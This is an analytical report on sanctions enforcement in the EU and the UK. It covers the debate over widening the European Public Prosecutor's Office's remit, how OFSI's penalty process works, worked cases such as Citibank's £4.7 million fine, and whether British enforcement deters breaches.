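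The French and German justice ministers asked for that to change in a joint article on 29 November 2022. *Untapped Potential at the European Public Prosecutor’s Office* (2026), a paper by Elie Cavigneaux for the German foreign-policy institute SWP, explains why they failed. The treaty requires every member state to agree, including those outside EPPO. Hungary under Orbán was one obstacle, but some of EPPO's own members also had doubts. In 2024 the Dutch government circulated a paper on strengthening cooperation in sanctions enforcement that did not mention EPPO. The Dutch had led the call for a European OFAC, so they did not oppose central bodies in general, but they may have been more willing to share analysis than criminal powers.

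A majority of governments could add sanctions offences to the directive that defines crimes against the EU budget. Cavigneaux points out that this would not be enough to let the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) prosecute them, because its mandate would still cover only the Union's financial interests. Someone would have to argue that paying a sanctioned businessman harms the EU budget, and that argument is weak.

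Cavigneaux's case for EPPO rests mainly on EPPO's record with VAT fraud. EPPO could see the whole of a fraud that crossed several borders when each national prosecutor saw only a fragment. At the end of 2025 it had 3,602 open investigations, 35% more than a year earlier, with estimated damage of €67.3 billion. Sanctions evaders often use the same chains of shell companies as VAT fraudsters. The investigation of the yacht *Dilbar*, linked to Alisher Usmanov, involved authorities in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and countries outside the EU.

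The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Cavigneaux compares the €527.4 million in recoverable losses that OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, identified in 2021 with the €45 billion in VAT cases that EPPO was investigating in 2025, and infers that earlier reporting missed a great deal. But OLAF counted EU money that could be recovered, while EPPO's totals are estimates from unfinished investigations and include losses to national budgets. Recoveries can be far smaller than estimated losses. In a VAT case known as "Moby Dick", the estimated losses were about €520 million and the courts confiscated assets worth about €40 million.

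EPPO can already act when sanctions evasion is combined with VAT fraud or misuse of EU funds, yet Cavigneaux's paper found no documented EPPO case connected with the Russia sanctions. This is awkward for the paper's argument, because if sanctions evasion often overlapped with these crimes, one would expect at least a few cases. Prosecutors may be charging only the tax fraud, which they know how to prove, or the overlap may be smaller than the theory suggests.

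Political conditions for a central body have improved since 2022. Poland and Sweden joined EPPO in 2024, bringing its membership to 24 states, and Hungary's new prime minister, Péter Magyar, has said his country will join. On 9 September 2026 Kaja Kallas, the EU's High Representative, suggested to member states' ambassadors that EPPO should take over sanctions-evasion cases. She gave no details, according to РБК-Україна's *У ЄС хочуть передати справи про обхід санкцій проти РФ єдиній прокуратурі*. In November the Council of the EU's *European Public Prosecutor's Office* still described EPPO's remit as crimes against the EU budget.

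The Commission was due to review EPPO's mandate in 2026. Cavigneaux wants France and Germany to use the review to reopen the question, and to seek help from Lithuania, which chairs the Council in the first half of 2027. EPPO may first have to defend the powers it has. In October its outgoing chief, Laura Codruța Kövesi, said she feared the office would be quietly killed off for doing its job, as Ζερβού reported in *Κοβέσι στο POLITICO* (2026).

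### Lead nations

The same opinion article in The Brussels Times sets out the lead-nation model, in which one or more member states would pay for well-staffed units that collect and analyse data on evasion for themselves and for the EU. It presents this as a short-term answer and a central body as the long-term goal.

Germany and Latvia look like natural places to study whether central enforcement works better. Germany created its Central Office for Sanctions Enforcement because regional governments had been doing most of the work, which SWP notes limited the effectiveness of controls. That reform is a small version of the one proposed for the EU, so comparing German cases from before and after 2023 would be a useful test of the idea.

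A lead nation could start next year without anyone's permission. It could trace a network, write up the evidence and send it to the country where the suspects live, but it could not search an office there or make a reluctant prosecutor bring charges. It might also be slower to investigate its own exporters than its neighbours'.

### What a central body could fix

Governments have objected to EPPO mainly because they want to keep sovereignty over criminal law. In 2013 the Commission proposed a highly centralised prosecutor and the member states rejected it, which is why EPPO works through national courts. Supporters of a wider mandate can reply that this compromise already protects national courts, and that the 2024 directive has defined most of the offences. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of the European Parliament, regards national control as part of the problem. She argues in Guildhall's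 *The European Parliament proposes establishing a single EU prosecutor* that some states have closer trade ties with Russia and are open to lobbying by their own industries. The proposal would reduce a government's control over cases against large local employers.

Gregorová gives other reasons why cases fail, and a European prosecutor would help with only some of them. National prosecutors often lack money and specialists, and a central office could pool both. But companies also say they did not know who the final customer was, and proving intent would be no easier for a European prosecutor than for a national one. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates would also not have to hand over evidence just because an EU body requested it. The EU's sanctions envoy can ask such countries to cooperate but has no money to offer them. The best argument for an agency over a prosecutor is probably that an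 agency could fine companies without proving intent, as OFAC does, though this would require a new law as well as a new office.

Sandro Gozi, another member of the European Parliament, is open to a wider mandate for EPPO but thinks the main weakness is in gathering information and monitoring compliance. BlackSeaNews reported his view in *В Европарламенте допустили расширение полномочий Европейской прокуратуры в сфере санкций*. If he is right, a wider mandate would make prosecution more consistent but would not uncover many new cases. National customs, tax and intelligence services hold much of the information. The lead-nation article proposes collecting it in a central data hub, but an intelligence service may hesitate to share a source's report with 27 governments, one or two of which may be friendly with the target. A small group of states that trust each other might share more.

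Duplication is a stronger objection to a new agency than to a wider role for EPPO. OLAF has already coordinated an investigation into the suspected export of more than 760 vehicles to Russia in breach of sanctions (OLAF, 2026). Europol, the EU's police agency, gained a mandate over sanctions breaches in 2025, and Eurojust helps national prosecutors work together. A new coordinating agency would add another office to consult. EPPO, if given a wider role, could charge suspects, which none of these bodies can do.

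Any new body would also take years to build. EPPO opened in 2021, eight years after the Commission proposed it, and AMLA will be fully operational in 2028, seven years after its proposal. At that pace, a sanctions agency proposed in 2027 would be ready in 2034 or 2035. Extending EPPO's mandate would probably be quicker, since the prosecutors and their offices already exist, but all 27 leaders would have to agree first.

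## How does the UK's sanctions office investigate and punish a breach?

The Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), which handles civil enforcement in Britain, dates from 31 March 2016, according to Shearman & Sterling's *UK Policing and Crime Act Receives Royal Assent* (2017), a law firm's note. Its purpose was to make sure that companies understood financial sanctions and to see that they were enforced. For its first year, OFSI could not fine anyone. The only way to punish a breach was to prosecute it, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a demanding standard when a bank has merely misread a name. In January 2017, Parliament passed the *Policing and Crime Act 2017*, which gave the Treasury civil penalties as an alternative to prosecution. The part of the Act headed *Civil sanctions* took effect on 1 April 2017.

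OFSI has almost no say in who the targets are. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (the Foreign Office) designates them, except under the domestic counter-terrorism programme, where OFSI leads. British ministers can therefore list someone without asking any other government. The UK Government's enforcement strategy divides the rest of the work like this:

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
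| Licensing payments that a financial sanction would forbid | OFSI |
| Civil penalties for breaches of financial sanctions | OFSI |
| Criminal investigation of those breaches | National Crime Agency |
| Checking that financial firms have adequate controls | Financial Conduct Authority |
| Trade sanctions | Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation, and the customs authority (HMRC) |

OFSI can pass a case to the National Crime Agency if it suspects deliberate concealment, forged documents or organised crime. The prosecuting authority then decides whether the evidence is strong enough and whether a trial would be in the public interest. The maximum prison sentence is seven years. OFSI can fine one person while prosecutors charge another over the same events. It can also fine a director or manager separately from the company if that person agreed to the breach or let it happen through neglect.

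### Fines without proof of knowledge

Under the 2017 Act as Parliament first passed it, OFSI could fine a person only if it was satisfied that they had broken a sanction and that they had known this or had reasonable cause to suspect it. OFSI had to find both more likely than not, which is the civil standard of proof. OFSI's *Penalty Publication Notice MML* shows the old test applied to a company that had ordered a payment of £416,590.92 to a designated person in February 2018. OFSI had to conclude that the company knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, where the money would end up.

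In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Parliament dropped the requirement that OFSI prove in civil cases that the offender knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaching sanctions. The change applies to breaches from 15 June 2022. Civil liability in Britain is now strict, as it is in the United States, except that OFSI must still show intent if it accuses someone of circumventing a sanction. In other civil cases, what the offender knew affects only how seriously OFSI treats the breach. Prosecutors must still prove knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect in criminal cases.

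The change affected the outcome of a case against Apple Distribution International, an Irish subsidiary of Apple. In its *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), OFSI accepted that the company neither knew nor had reason to suspect that two payments in the summer of 2022 would breach sanctions, but fined it anyway. Two similar payments from April 2022 were worth nearly twice as much, at £1,160,278.39, but OFSI did not treat them as breaches because they came before the new rule.

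### What OFSI can demand to know

Banks and certain other firms must tell OFSI if they hold frozen assets, deal with a designated person or suspect a breach. Anyone who holds frozen assets must also report them once a year. OFSI can also demand information from anyone in order to trace a designated person's wealth, check compliance or gather evidence. Refusing without a reasonable excuse can be a crime.

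OFSI penalised Svarog, a fuel-shipping company registered in Britain but run from Cyprus, solely for failing to answer such a demand in time (*Publication Notice Svarog*). OFSI had issued a general licence for winding down business with Sovcomflot, a designated Russian shipping company. Svarog also did not respond to the later notice of the penalty.

Since February 2026 OFSI has had a quicker process for such cases, with fixed fines of £5,000 or £10,000. A first or second late report will normally bring only a private warning. Some respondents to OFSI's public consultation thought the fines too small to deter anyone, and a company hiding a multimillion-pound breach would rather pay £10,000 than hand over its documents. OFSI can still use the full penalty process in serious cases, where the fine can reach £1 million or more.

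### A case from first report to final appeal

OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance* (9 February 2026 version) sets out how OFSI handles a case. Suppose the Foreign Office has also listed Marr, and a manufacturer in Sheffield pays Kestrel Metals £3 million for copper. The freeze covers Kestrel, even though it is not on any British list, because Marr owns 60% of it and the freeze extends to any company that a designated person owns or controls, directly or indirectly. If Marr had sold most of his shares to a cousin, the freeze might still apply, because OFSI also looks for control through proxies, trusts, loans and side agreements.

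A few weeks after the payment, someone in the manufacturer's accounts department reads about Marr in a newspaper. The company should report at once, even if it has only some of the facts, and send the rest later. A report counts as voluntary only if OFSI has not already asked about the breach.

OFSI usually tells a company that it is under investigation. The company then has 15 business days to ask to join the early account scheme, under which it investigates itself. If OFSI agrees, the two sides decide the scope of the investigation, and the company normally has up to six months to hand over a full account with supporting documents. A senior person must vouch for the account, and OFSI may insist that an outside firm do the work. Individuals can't use the scheme, because OFSI doubts that people can investigate themselves independently.

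Whoever gathers the facts, OFSI decides whether there was a breach and whether it had a nexus to the UK. It then gives the case two ratings. Severity depends on the sum involved, the harm to the purpose of the sanctions, any deliberate circumvention, and how much the particular sanctions programme matters to British foreign policy. Conduct covers what the company knew or should have known, how well it managed its risks, how carefully it checked who owned its customer, and whether it had broken the rules before. Together the ratings give a level from 1 to 4:

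| Severity of the breach | Conduct counts in the offender's favour | Conduct is neutral | Conduct counts against the offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| High | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A Level 1 case is likely to end in a private warning, and a Level 2 case in a published notice that usually names the offender but imposes no fine. At Level 3, OFSI will probably impose a penalty, with a baseline of up to 75% of the legal maximum. OFSI may first send a Level 4 case for criminal investigation. If the case stays civil, the baseline penalty is likely to be between 75% and 100% of the maximum.

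Five of the matrix's nine boxes are Level 3, where the baseline can range from a token sum to three-quarters of the maximum. A company can tell from the matrix that it should expect a fine, but not how large. OFSI can also depart from the matrix when it thinks the facts justify it.

The legal maximum is £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater. For a £3 million payment it is therefore £1.5 million. If OFSI puts the Sheffield case at Level 3 and chooses half the maximum, the baseline is £750,000. Three discounts are available:

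- up to 30% for voluntary disclosure and cooperation;
- up to 20% for an early account;
- 20% for settling.

OFSI adds together the discounts that apply and takes the total off the baseline. If the manufacturer earns the full 30% and settles, it pays £375,000. If it also provides a complete early account, it pays £225,000.

During the consultation, several firms objected that an internal investigation could cost more than the early account discount would save. The objection was reasonable, since the discount is worth at most £150,000 to the manufacturer and a thorough inquiry by outside lawyers might well cost more. OFSI (2026) responded by making the discount available whether or not the company later settles, and said it did not expect most cases to use the scheme.

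The disclosure discount caused a sharper disagreement. It used to go up to 50% in all but the gravest penalty cases, and OFSI's *Penalty Publication Notice LBG 2026* (2026) records that Bank of Scotland received the full 50% under those earlier rules. Many respondents warned that a cut to 30% would discourage firms from reporting their own breaches, but OFSI decided that a 50% discount risked weakening the deterrent. A company can still get 50% off, but now it usually has to settle and give up its right to appeal.

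Settlement talks start when OFSI formally notifies the company that it intends to impose a penalty, and they normally last 30 business days. The company must agree not to contest OFSI's findings, but it doesn't have to admit the breach. It can comment on the summary that OFSI will publish, but it can't stay anonymous. OFSI is less likely to offer talks if the company broke the sanctions knowingly or tried to get round them.

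A company that disputes the penalty has the same 30 business days to object in writing. If OFSI confirms the penalty, the company can ask for a review by a Treasury minister, who may delegate it to a senior official. The reviewer can uphold the penalty, change the amount or cancel it. The company can appeal to the Upper Tribunal only after this review. It has 28 days to do so and can appeal on any ground. OFSI is part of the Treasury, so the tribunal is the first body outside the department to consider the case.

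### The plan to double the maximum

In January 2026 OFSI announced that it would seek to raise the maximum fine to £2 million or the full value of the breach, whichever is greater. This would double the limit for a breach of any size. It requires legislation, which the UK Government has promised only "when parliamentary time allows". The change had not become law by August 2026, when OFSI fined Citibank under the existing limit.

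Some respondents asked why OFSI wanted a higher maximum when it seldom came near the existing one. OFSI answered that future cases might be worse. It also consulted on tying the maximum to a company's turnover, as the EU's 2024 directive allows, and on setting a maximum for each breach instead of each case, but adopted neither. A maximum for each breach would have greatly increased the possible penalties for banks, which can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times. If the £1 million figure had applied separately to each of the 970 payments in the Citibank case, the maximum would have been at least £970 million instead of under £10 million.

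### Citibank's 970 payments

On 11 August 2026, OFSI fined the London branch of the American bank Citibank £4,732,830.58. *UK*, a post by the law firm Duane Morris, ranks it as OFSI's second-largest fine to date. The branch had Russian corporate clients and made payments for Russian banks, so the wave of sanctions in 2022 affected it heavily. Most of the breaches occurred between February and November that year. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) explains what went wrong and how OFSI calculated the fine.

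Sovcomflot accounted for about a third of the payments. OFSI listed the company as "Sovcomflot", but Citibank's customer records had it as "PAO Sovcomflot". PAO is the Russian abbreviation for a public company, like "plc" in Britain. The bank had not set up its screening software to allow for the prefix, so the software treated the two names as materially different and raised no alert. As a result, 32 accounts belonging to 29 entities that Sovcomflot owned or controlled remained active. The bank processed 328 transactions on them, worth about £5.4 million, that it should have stopped from the day of the designation.

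The bank also screened payments too early, before an automated processor chose the correspondent banks that would carry them. The processor chose from an internal list that nobody had checked against the sanctions lists and that included Russian banks the UK had since designated. The bank did not screen the payments again, so 19 of them, worth about £26,000 in total, went through designated banks. The same ordering caused a much larger problem in September and October 2022, with 14 payments worth about £4 million between companies that a designated Russian owned or controlled. The software had screened these payments before Citibank London joined the chain, and staff then failed to notice that UK law now applied. Bank of America had a similar problem with its routing directory.

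Some of the payments might have been legal under general licences that allowed people to wind down their dealings with designated firms. But since no alert had gone off, nobody at the bank had checked whether a licence applied. The bank and OFSI had to find out afterwards by writing to the other parties, which prolonged the investigation.

OFSI rated the severity high and the conduct aggravating, which made it a Level 4 case. It found no intention to break the law. The calculation went as follows:

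| Step | How OFSI reached it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the breaches | 970 payments | £19,720,127.43 |
| Legal maximum | 50% of that value | £9,860,063.72 |
| Baseline | 80% of the maximum | £7,888,050.97 |
| Discounts | 20% for disclosure and cooperation, plus 20% for settling | −£3,155,220.39 |
| Penalty | 60% of the baseline | £4,732,830.58 |

OFSI gave the baseline as a sum of money, and the 80% is calculated from the figures. The final penalty is 24% of the value of the breaches. Under the planned maximum, the same percentages would have produced a fine of about £9.5 million.

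The total used to calculate the fine is open to argument. About £4.3 million of it came from payments made within 24 hours of a designation, and OFSI does not necessarily expect a bank's filters to catch payments that soon. OFSI treated the timing as strongly mitigating for these payments but kept them in the total because similar breaches followed. Excluding them, with every percentage unchanged, would have cut the fine by about £1 million.

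The disclosure discount, however, looks generous. OFSI learned of breaches worth about £6.9 million, including the Sovcomflot ones, only because it wrote to the bank. Citibank volunteered about £4 million more, but took seven to ten months to do so. More than half of the breaches by value were therefore either disclosed late or not volunteered at all. The bank also reported frozen assets late 53 times, by an average of 274 days. Its first explanation of the Sovcomflot failure was incomplete, and OFSI did not learn the real cause until August 2025. In the bank's favour, it had answered OFSI's voluntary requests for information, offered technical briefings and reported most of the breaches itself. A spokesperson told City AM that the bank had cooperated throughout (*Citibank hit with £5m fine for violating UK sanctions on Russia*).

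Settlement did little to shorten the case. Talks began on 1 July 2026 and ended on 11 August, their thirtieth business day. By then the investigation had run for more than three and a half years. Firms had predicted this in the consultation, because settlement talks start only after the slow part of a case is over.

### How an Irish company came under UK law

Apple Distribution International pays app developers the money they earn through the App Store. It is an Irish company, but it makes these payments from an account at a bank in the UK. One of the developers was Okko, a Russian streaming service. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, had owned Okko until May 2022, when it sold the business to a Russian company called JSC New Opportunities. Britain had already designated Sberbank, but not the buyer. The next steps came close together:

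- On 6 June 2022 the Apple subsidiary told its UK bank to pay Okko £356,429.27.
- On 29 June the Foreign Office designated New Opportunities, and the freeze extended to Okko.
- On 30 June the first payment went through, and the subsidiary ordered a second, for £279,189.48.
- On 28 July the second payment went through.

The subsidiary had relied on developers to certify their own status and on outside vendors for data on who owned them. The vendors missed the sale of Okko, although several press articles had reported it. The company eventually commissioned an outside report on Okko's ownership and disclosed the payments to OFSI in October 2022.

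The maximum penalty was £1 million, because half of the £635,618.75 it had paid was less than that. OFSI set a baseline of £600,000 and reduced it by 35% for disclosure and settlement, under transitional terms, to £390,000. The fine was 61% of the value of the payments, a far larger share than Citibank paid in a case that OFSI considered more serious. Because the legal maximum is never less than £1 million, OFSI can fine small breaches more heavily in proportion to their size.

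The Irish company was not a UK person, so UK sanctions applied only to what it did in the UK. OFSI held that it had acted there by instructing a UK bank and, in particular, by failing to cancel the instructions. The first payment was a breach only because of that failure. The order was lawful when the company gave it on 6 June, because Okko's new owner was not yet on any British list. But the owner was designated about a day before the money moved, and the company left the order in place. OFSI conceded that the company had little time to act, and penalised the first payment only because a second one followed.

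Mayer Brown's *UK Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) identifies this as OFSI's first penalty on a non-UK company for something it did in the UK. Lawyers differ on how new the reasoning is. Crowell & Moring's *OFSI Imposes £390,000 Penalty on Apple Subsidiary for Russian Sanctions Breaches* calls it a marked expansion of the jurisdiction OFSI claims and compares it to the American practice of pursuing foreigners who cause Americans to break sanctions. Duane Morris' *United Kingdom* describes it as consistent with older positions. Both could be right, since OFSI may have held this legal view for years before fining anyone based on it.

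No tribunal has ruled on this view in this case, because the company gave up its right to appeal when it settled. A company that did appeal could argue that when its staff in Ireland fail to cancel a payment, the failure happens in Ireland. OFSI would probably answer that the account, the bank and the pending order were all in the UK.

Apple's subsidiary had a closer connection to the UK than the one that brought Adani under American law. The subsidiary held the British account itself and instructed the bank, while Adani's payments passed through American banks further down the chain. A foreign company whose payment merely passed through a London correspondent bank would be a harder case for OFSI, although OFSI lists the use of UK clearing services among the things that might create a nexus.

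## Is UK enforcement strong enough to deter?

OFSI had 27 staff in 2016-17 and about 40 in early 2022, when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine multiplied its work. Its director later told Parliament that it had about 150. The number of suspected breaches has not grown with the office. OFSI's latest annual review, for 2024-25, records 473 in 2022-23, 396 in 2023-24 and 394 in 2024-25, when 329 of them concerned Russia. OFSI now closes more cases than it did in 2022-23, when it closed 74. It closed 255 in 2023-24 and 214 in 2024-25.

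In April 2025 OFSI had 240 cases under active investigation. That number looks low, because over those three years OFSI recorded 720 more cases than it closed. Some suspected breaches may be waiting in a queue and not counted as active.

### Two fines from 214 closed cases

The cases that OFSI closed in 2024-25 ended like this:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| No recordable activity | 53 |
| No breach | 54 |
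| Closed without deciding whether there was a breach | 76 |
| Breach, warning letter (one also referred to a regulator) | 23 |
| Breach, fine | 2 |
| Other | 5 |

The rows add up to 213, one short of OFSI's total. The two fines are 0.9% of closed cases, but this understates how strict OFSI was, because in half the cases it found no breach or nothing to record. OFSI issued a warning or a fine for a breach in 25 cases, and the two fines are 8% of those. If all 76 undecided cases were also breaches, the fines would be 2% of breaches.

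So OFSI fined between one in 50 and one in 12 of the breaches it looked at. That range covers only cases closed in a single year, and easy cases close first. The Citibank investigation, for example, was already running in 2024-25 and ended in a £4.7 million fine more than a year later. The range also excludes breaches that OFSI never heard of.

OFSI reported a total of 57 enforcement actions for the same year. The table shows 25 of them, all warnings or fines. It excludes the other 32, which came under the counter-terrorism sanctions and are handled by a specialist team. Those 32 include public notices about three charities that had not answered OFSI's requests for information.

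### The fines to date

OFSI had concluded 21 public enforcement actions by October 2026, according to *Sanctions are a National Priority*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. Three were notices without a fine. The other 18 appear below under the year OFSI announced them. Most come from *Financial sanctions enforcement*, OFSI's running list of its decisions.

| Year | Fines | Total |
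|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Raphaels Bank £5,000; Travelex £10,000; Telia Carrier £146,341 | £161,341 |
| 2021 | TransferGo £50,000; ClearJunction £36,393 | £86,393 |
| 2022 | Tracerco £15,000; Hong Kong Wines and Spirits Competition £30,000 | £45,000 |
| 2024 | Integral Concierge Services £15,000 | £15,000 |
| 2025 | Herbert Smith Freehills' Moscow office £465,000; Svarog £5,000; Markom £300,000; Colorcon £152,750 | £922,750 |
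| 2026 | Bank of Scotland £160,000; Apple's Irish subsidiary £390,000; Deutsche Bank £165,000; Sabre £1,000,921; Citibank £4,732,831 | £6,448,752 |
| All years, without Standard Chartered | 17 fines | about £7.7 million |
| Standard Chartered, 2020 | 1 case, two penalties | £20.47 million |

Standard Chartered needs its own row because it accounts for 73% of all the penalty money. Between April 2015 and January 2018, the British bank made more than a hundred loans, worth hundreds of millions of pounds, to DenizBank in Turkey. Sberbank owned almost all of DenizBank, so the EU's restrictions on Sberbank, which Britain still applied at the time, also covered DenizBank. OFSI imposed penalties of £7.69 million and £12.77 million.

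That one case still inflates OFSI's reported record. Firth and O'Connor (2026) write in a note for the law firm WilmerHale, *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions*, that OFSI has made 18 public decisions and imposed more than £22 million in penalties since 2021. Both figures match OFSI's entire list from January 2019 to March 2026. Counting only from 2021 leaves 14 decisions and about £1.6 million.

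Excluding Standard Chartered, 84% of the total value of fines dates from 2026, and most of that comes from Sabre and Citibank. Both cases concern conduct that took place mainly in 2022, so the increase may reflect old investigations ending more than harsher enforcement. Citibank's fine in August was the most recent as of early December 2026.

### How large is a typical fine?

The median fine is about £150,000, which is 1.5% of a year's sales for a company with a turnover of £10 million and 0.0015% for one with a turnover of £10 billion. OFSI's list ranges from the organiser of a wine competition to Deutsche Bank, which paid £165,000. The bank takes in roughly €30 billion a year, so it earns that amount in three or four minutes.

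A fine large enough to hurt Deutsche Bank would have been hard to justify, so the one it received was not necessarily lenient. The bank had screened the recipient of its two payments, but its data vendor had no record of who owned the company, and OFSI found no sign that the bank knew or suspected anything. Burness Paull (2026), a Scottish law firm, values the payments at £635,618.75, the same sum as in the Apple case, and Firth and O'Connor infer that both fines arose from the same transactions.

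Comparing each fine with the value of the breach avoids the problem of firm size:

| Firm | Value of the breach | Fine as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Scotland | just over £77,000 | over 200% |
| Markom | £416,591 | 72% |
| Apple's Irish subsidiary | £635,619 | 61% |
| Sabre | £2,634,002 | 38% |
| Deutsche Bank | £635,619 | 26% |
| Citibank | £19,720,127 | 24% |
| Herbert Smith Freehills' Moscow office | £3,932,392 | 12% |

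OFSI fined Bank of Scotland £160,000 after the bank handled 24 payments on a sanctioned man's current account (Greenberg Traurig, *UK’s OFSI Imposes £160,000 Penalty on Bank of Scotland*).

The Sabre case looks most like deliberate evasion. Sabre sells technology to airlines, and its lawyers told it in May 2022 that Britain had designated one of its customers, Ural Airlines, that same day. According to Duane Morris, Sabre kept serving and billing the airline. When Sabre's bank blocked the airline's payments, Sabre looked for a route that avoided Britain and tested it with a $200 payment to an American account. It reported itself in October 2022 but did not cut the airline off until December. OFSI also warned that software and data services can count as an "economic resource", which a freeze forbids anyone to supply.

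Duane Morris describes the fine as the legal maximum less 20%, which would be about £1,053,600. The actual fine was 38% of the value of the breach, which is consistent with a 20% reduction from a starting point of 95% of the maximum.

If a trader makes a 5% profit on forbidden deals and a fine on that scale from OFSI would cost him 38% of their value, breaking the law is profitable on average as long as the chance of a fine is below about 13% (5 ÷ 38). OFSI fined at most 8% of the breaches it acted on in 2024-25, and it does not detect them all. This comparison understates the deterrent, because the 8% includes trivial slips, and a trader caught evading sanctions on purpose would be much more likely to be fined and would also face legal bills, a suspicious bank and possibly prison. But it shows why the probability of a fine matters more here than its size.

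The UK Government's plan to double the maximum fine therefore addresses only part of the problem. The Insider's *UK to double fines for evading sanctions against Russia* (2026) reports that the Treasury repeated the promise on 1 September 2026. A higher limit would have affected the fines for Sabre and Citibank, which OFSI set near the top of the range before discounts. Fifteen of the 18 fines were below £500,000, and OFSI could have made most of them larger under the existing law.

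### The other British enforcers

OFSI's list leaves out much of what British authorities do about sanctions. The largest recent penalty came from the Financial Conduct Authority, which fined Starling Bank £29 million in October 2024, mainly for failures in its sanctions controls, according to Chambers and Partners. That is more than all 18 of OFSI's fines combined. Like the Dutch central bank, the Financial Conduct Authority can fine a firm for weak controls alone.

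Criminal cases are rare but increasing. In 2025 the National Crime Agency won its first convictions for breaching the financial sanctions on Russia. In June 2026 British forces boarded the *Smyrtos*, a tanker in Russia's shadow fleet, in the English Channel, and the agency charged its captain with delivering banned Russian oil. Duane Morris also reports that a group of arms dealers each received 16-year sentences. A single breach of financial sanctions carries at most seven years in prison, so those sentences must rest on other or additional charges.

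The agency can also take money without convicting anyone. It froze payments that a company called ENEX had received from China, because it suspected the company had helped ship stolen Ukrainian grain. ENEX later forfeited the money in a settlement and admitted no crime.

The tax and customs authority, HMRC, settles many trade cases by offering the company a "compound penalty" instead of prosecuting. It makes the offer only when it believes it has enough evidence to prosecute. For years it kept the companies' names secret, so the settlements could do little to deter other companies. In June 2026 it named Petrofac Facilities Management, which paid £569,157 for supplying banned goods and technical help to people connected with Russia. HMRC said it would now make naming a condition of settlement where appropriate.

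The Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation (OTSI) opened in October 2024 to handle civil cases about sanctioned services and about trade outside the UK. In 2025-26 it received 178 reports of possible breaches and closed 104 cases (OTSI, 2026). It found no breach in 41 of those cases, passed 40 to HMRC and fined nobody. OTSI can't act on breaches from before it opened, and OFSI took almost 22 months after gaining its own powers to impose its first fine, which was for £5,000. By the end of August 2026 OTSI had gone slightly longer than that without a fine, so the absence of fines is only now becoming a bad sign. It is more worrying that OTSI started only about 6% of its cases on its own initiative. Banks, law firms and others legally required to report supplied 62% of the reports.

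### What the critics say, and how OFSI answers

RUSI's Gonzalo Saiz Erausquin argues that the small number of cases, the low fines and the "relatively trivial and technical" nature of the breaches don't fit the government's claim that sanctions are a priority. In *New report finds UK’s enforcement of sanctions is “all bark and no bite”*, the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption calls weak enforcement the "Achilles' heel" of Britain's fight against economic crime. The charge of triviality has some basis, since one of OFSI's 21 public actions concerned a £250 cash withdrawal by a sanctioned person from an account at Wise, a payments company. The Sabre and Citibank cases are harder to dismiss as trivial, and Saiz Erausquin accepts that 2026 may mark a change.

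The complaint that OFSI is slow is stronger. Markom reported its forbidden payment to OFSI in October 2018, according to Baker McKenzie, and OFSI fined it in July 2025, nearly seven years later. Sabre waited three years and eight months, and the two firms involved in the Okko payments waited about three years. Firth and O'Connor think such delays discourage companies from coming forward. Delays also weaken the lesson for other companies, because by the time OFSI publishes a notice, the staff responsible may have left and the bank may have replaced the software.

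Of the 21 public actions, 13 followed a voluntary disclosure, and firms reported themselves in 54% of the cases OFSI recorded in 2024-25. Self-reports are a sign of deterrence, but they come mostly from banks and companies with compliance departments and a reputation to protect. A shell company set up to move a sanctioned person's money will not report itself, so an office that relies on self-reports will tend to punish careless firms while missing dishonest ones.

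OFSI responds that it is finding more cases itself. In the text of its annual review, it counts 151 cases in 2024-25 that did not come from self-reports, up from 108 the year before, while a table in the same review gives 180 for 2024-25. The share of such cases rose on either figure, but OFSI did little to uncover many of them, since the category includes press stories and banks' reports about their customers.

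OFSI also points to the £37 billion in frozen assets that firms reported to it for 2024, up from £24.4 billion. This is good evidence that banks freeze what they can identify, but poor evidence about evasion because the total excludes money that sanctioned people have hidden. Libyan assets make up £13 billion of the total, but nearly all of the increase came from Russian assets, which more than doubled from £10.2 billion to £22.5 billion. OFSI's separate running total, which values Russian assets at the time they were frozen, rose by less than £4 billion over roughly the same period, so most of the increase probably reflects changes in value or fuller reporting rather than new freezes.

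British banks may also obey UK sanctions because they fear US penalties. In RUSI's *UK sanctions watchdog flops in face of Russia’s war* (2024), Saiz Erausquin says that firms fear OFAC more than their national regulator. OFAC's penalties for 2025 totalled over $265 million, against less than £1 million from OFSI. A London bank that screens carefully to avoid US penalties will also catch most British targets, provided the United States has listed them. But the bank would have only British penalties to fear if it dealt with someone whom the UK had sanctioned but the United States had not.

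A guest commentary for RUSI criticises a May 2025 government review for stopping short of a single sanctions agency, or a centre where the different bodies would pool staff and information. It also criticises the "paltry data" on 150 disruptions that the National Crime Agency says it has carried out. Providing better data would be much easier than merging the bodies, and without that data nobody can tell whether the present division of work is failing.

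### What would count as success by 2029

OFSI (2026) published a strategy for 2026-29 in April. OFSI's two main targets are to submit 90% of new enforcement investigations for decision within 18 months, and to take no more than six months over half of the licensing cases it closes. It also intends to pursue more cases that begin with intelligence, starting in 2027.

The licensing target matters mainly to honest firms. The law firm Steptoe welcomes it because licences have taken so long in recent years. The target is not very ambitious, since it covers only half of licences and sets no time limit for the rest.

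The 18-month target could change enforcement a lot or very little, depending on how OFSI applies it. The 18 months start when the investigation begins, according to HSF Kramer, a law firm whose former Moscow office was fined by OFSI, so time that a report spends waiting for an investigator would not count. They end when the case goes to a decision-maker, before any settlement talks, ministerial review or appeal. The target covers only new investigations, not the backlog. OFSI could also meet it by quickly closing difficult cases without deciding whether there was a breach. It closed 76 cases without such a decision in 2024-25.

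An investigation that opens in early 2029 won't reach its deadline until the second half of 2030. A fair verdict at the end of the strategy can therefore cover only investigations opened before about October 2027. For those, four comparisons would be more informative than the target itself:

| Measure | Record so far | A good result by 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a firm's report to a published penalty | Three years or more in the Apple, Deutsche Bank and Sabre cases | Usually under two years |
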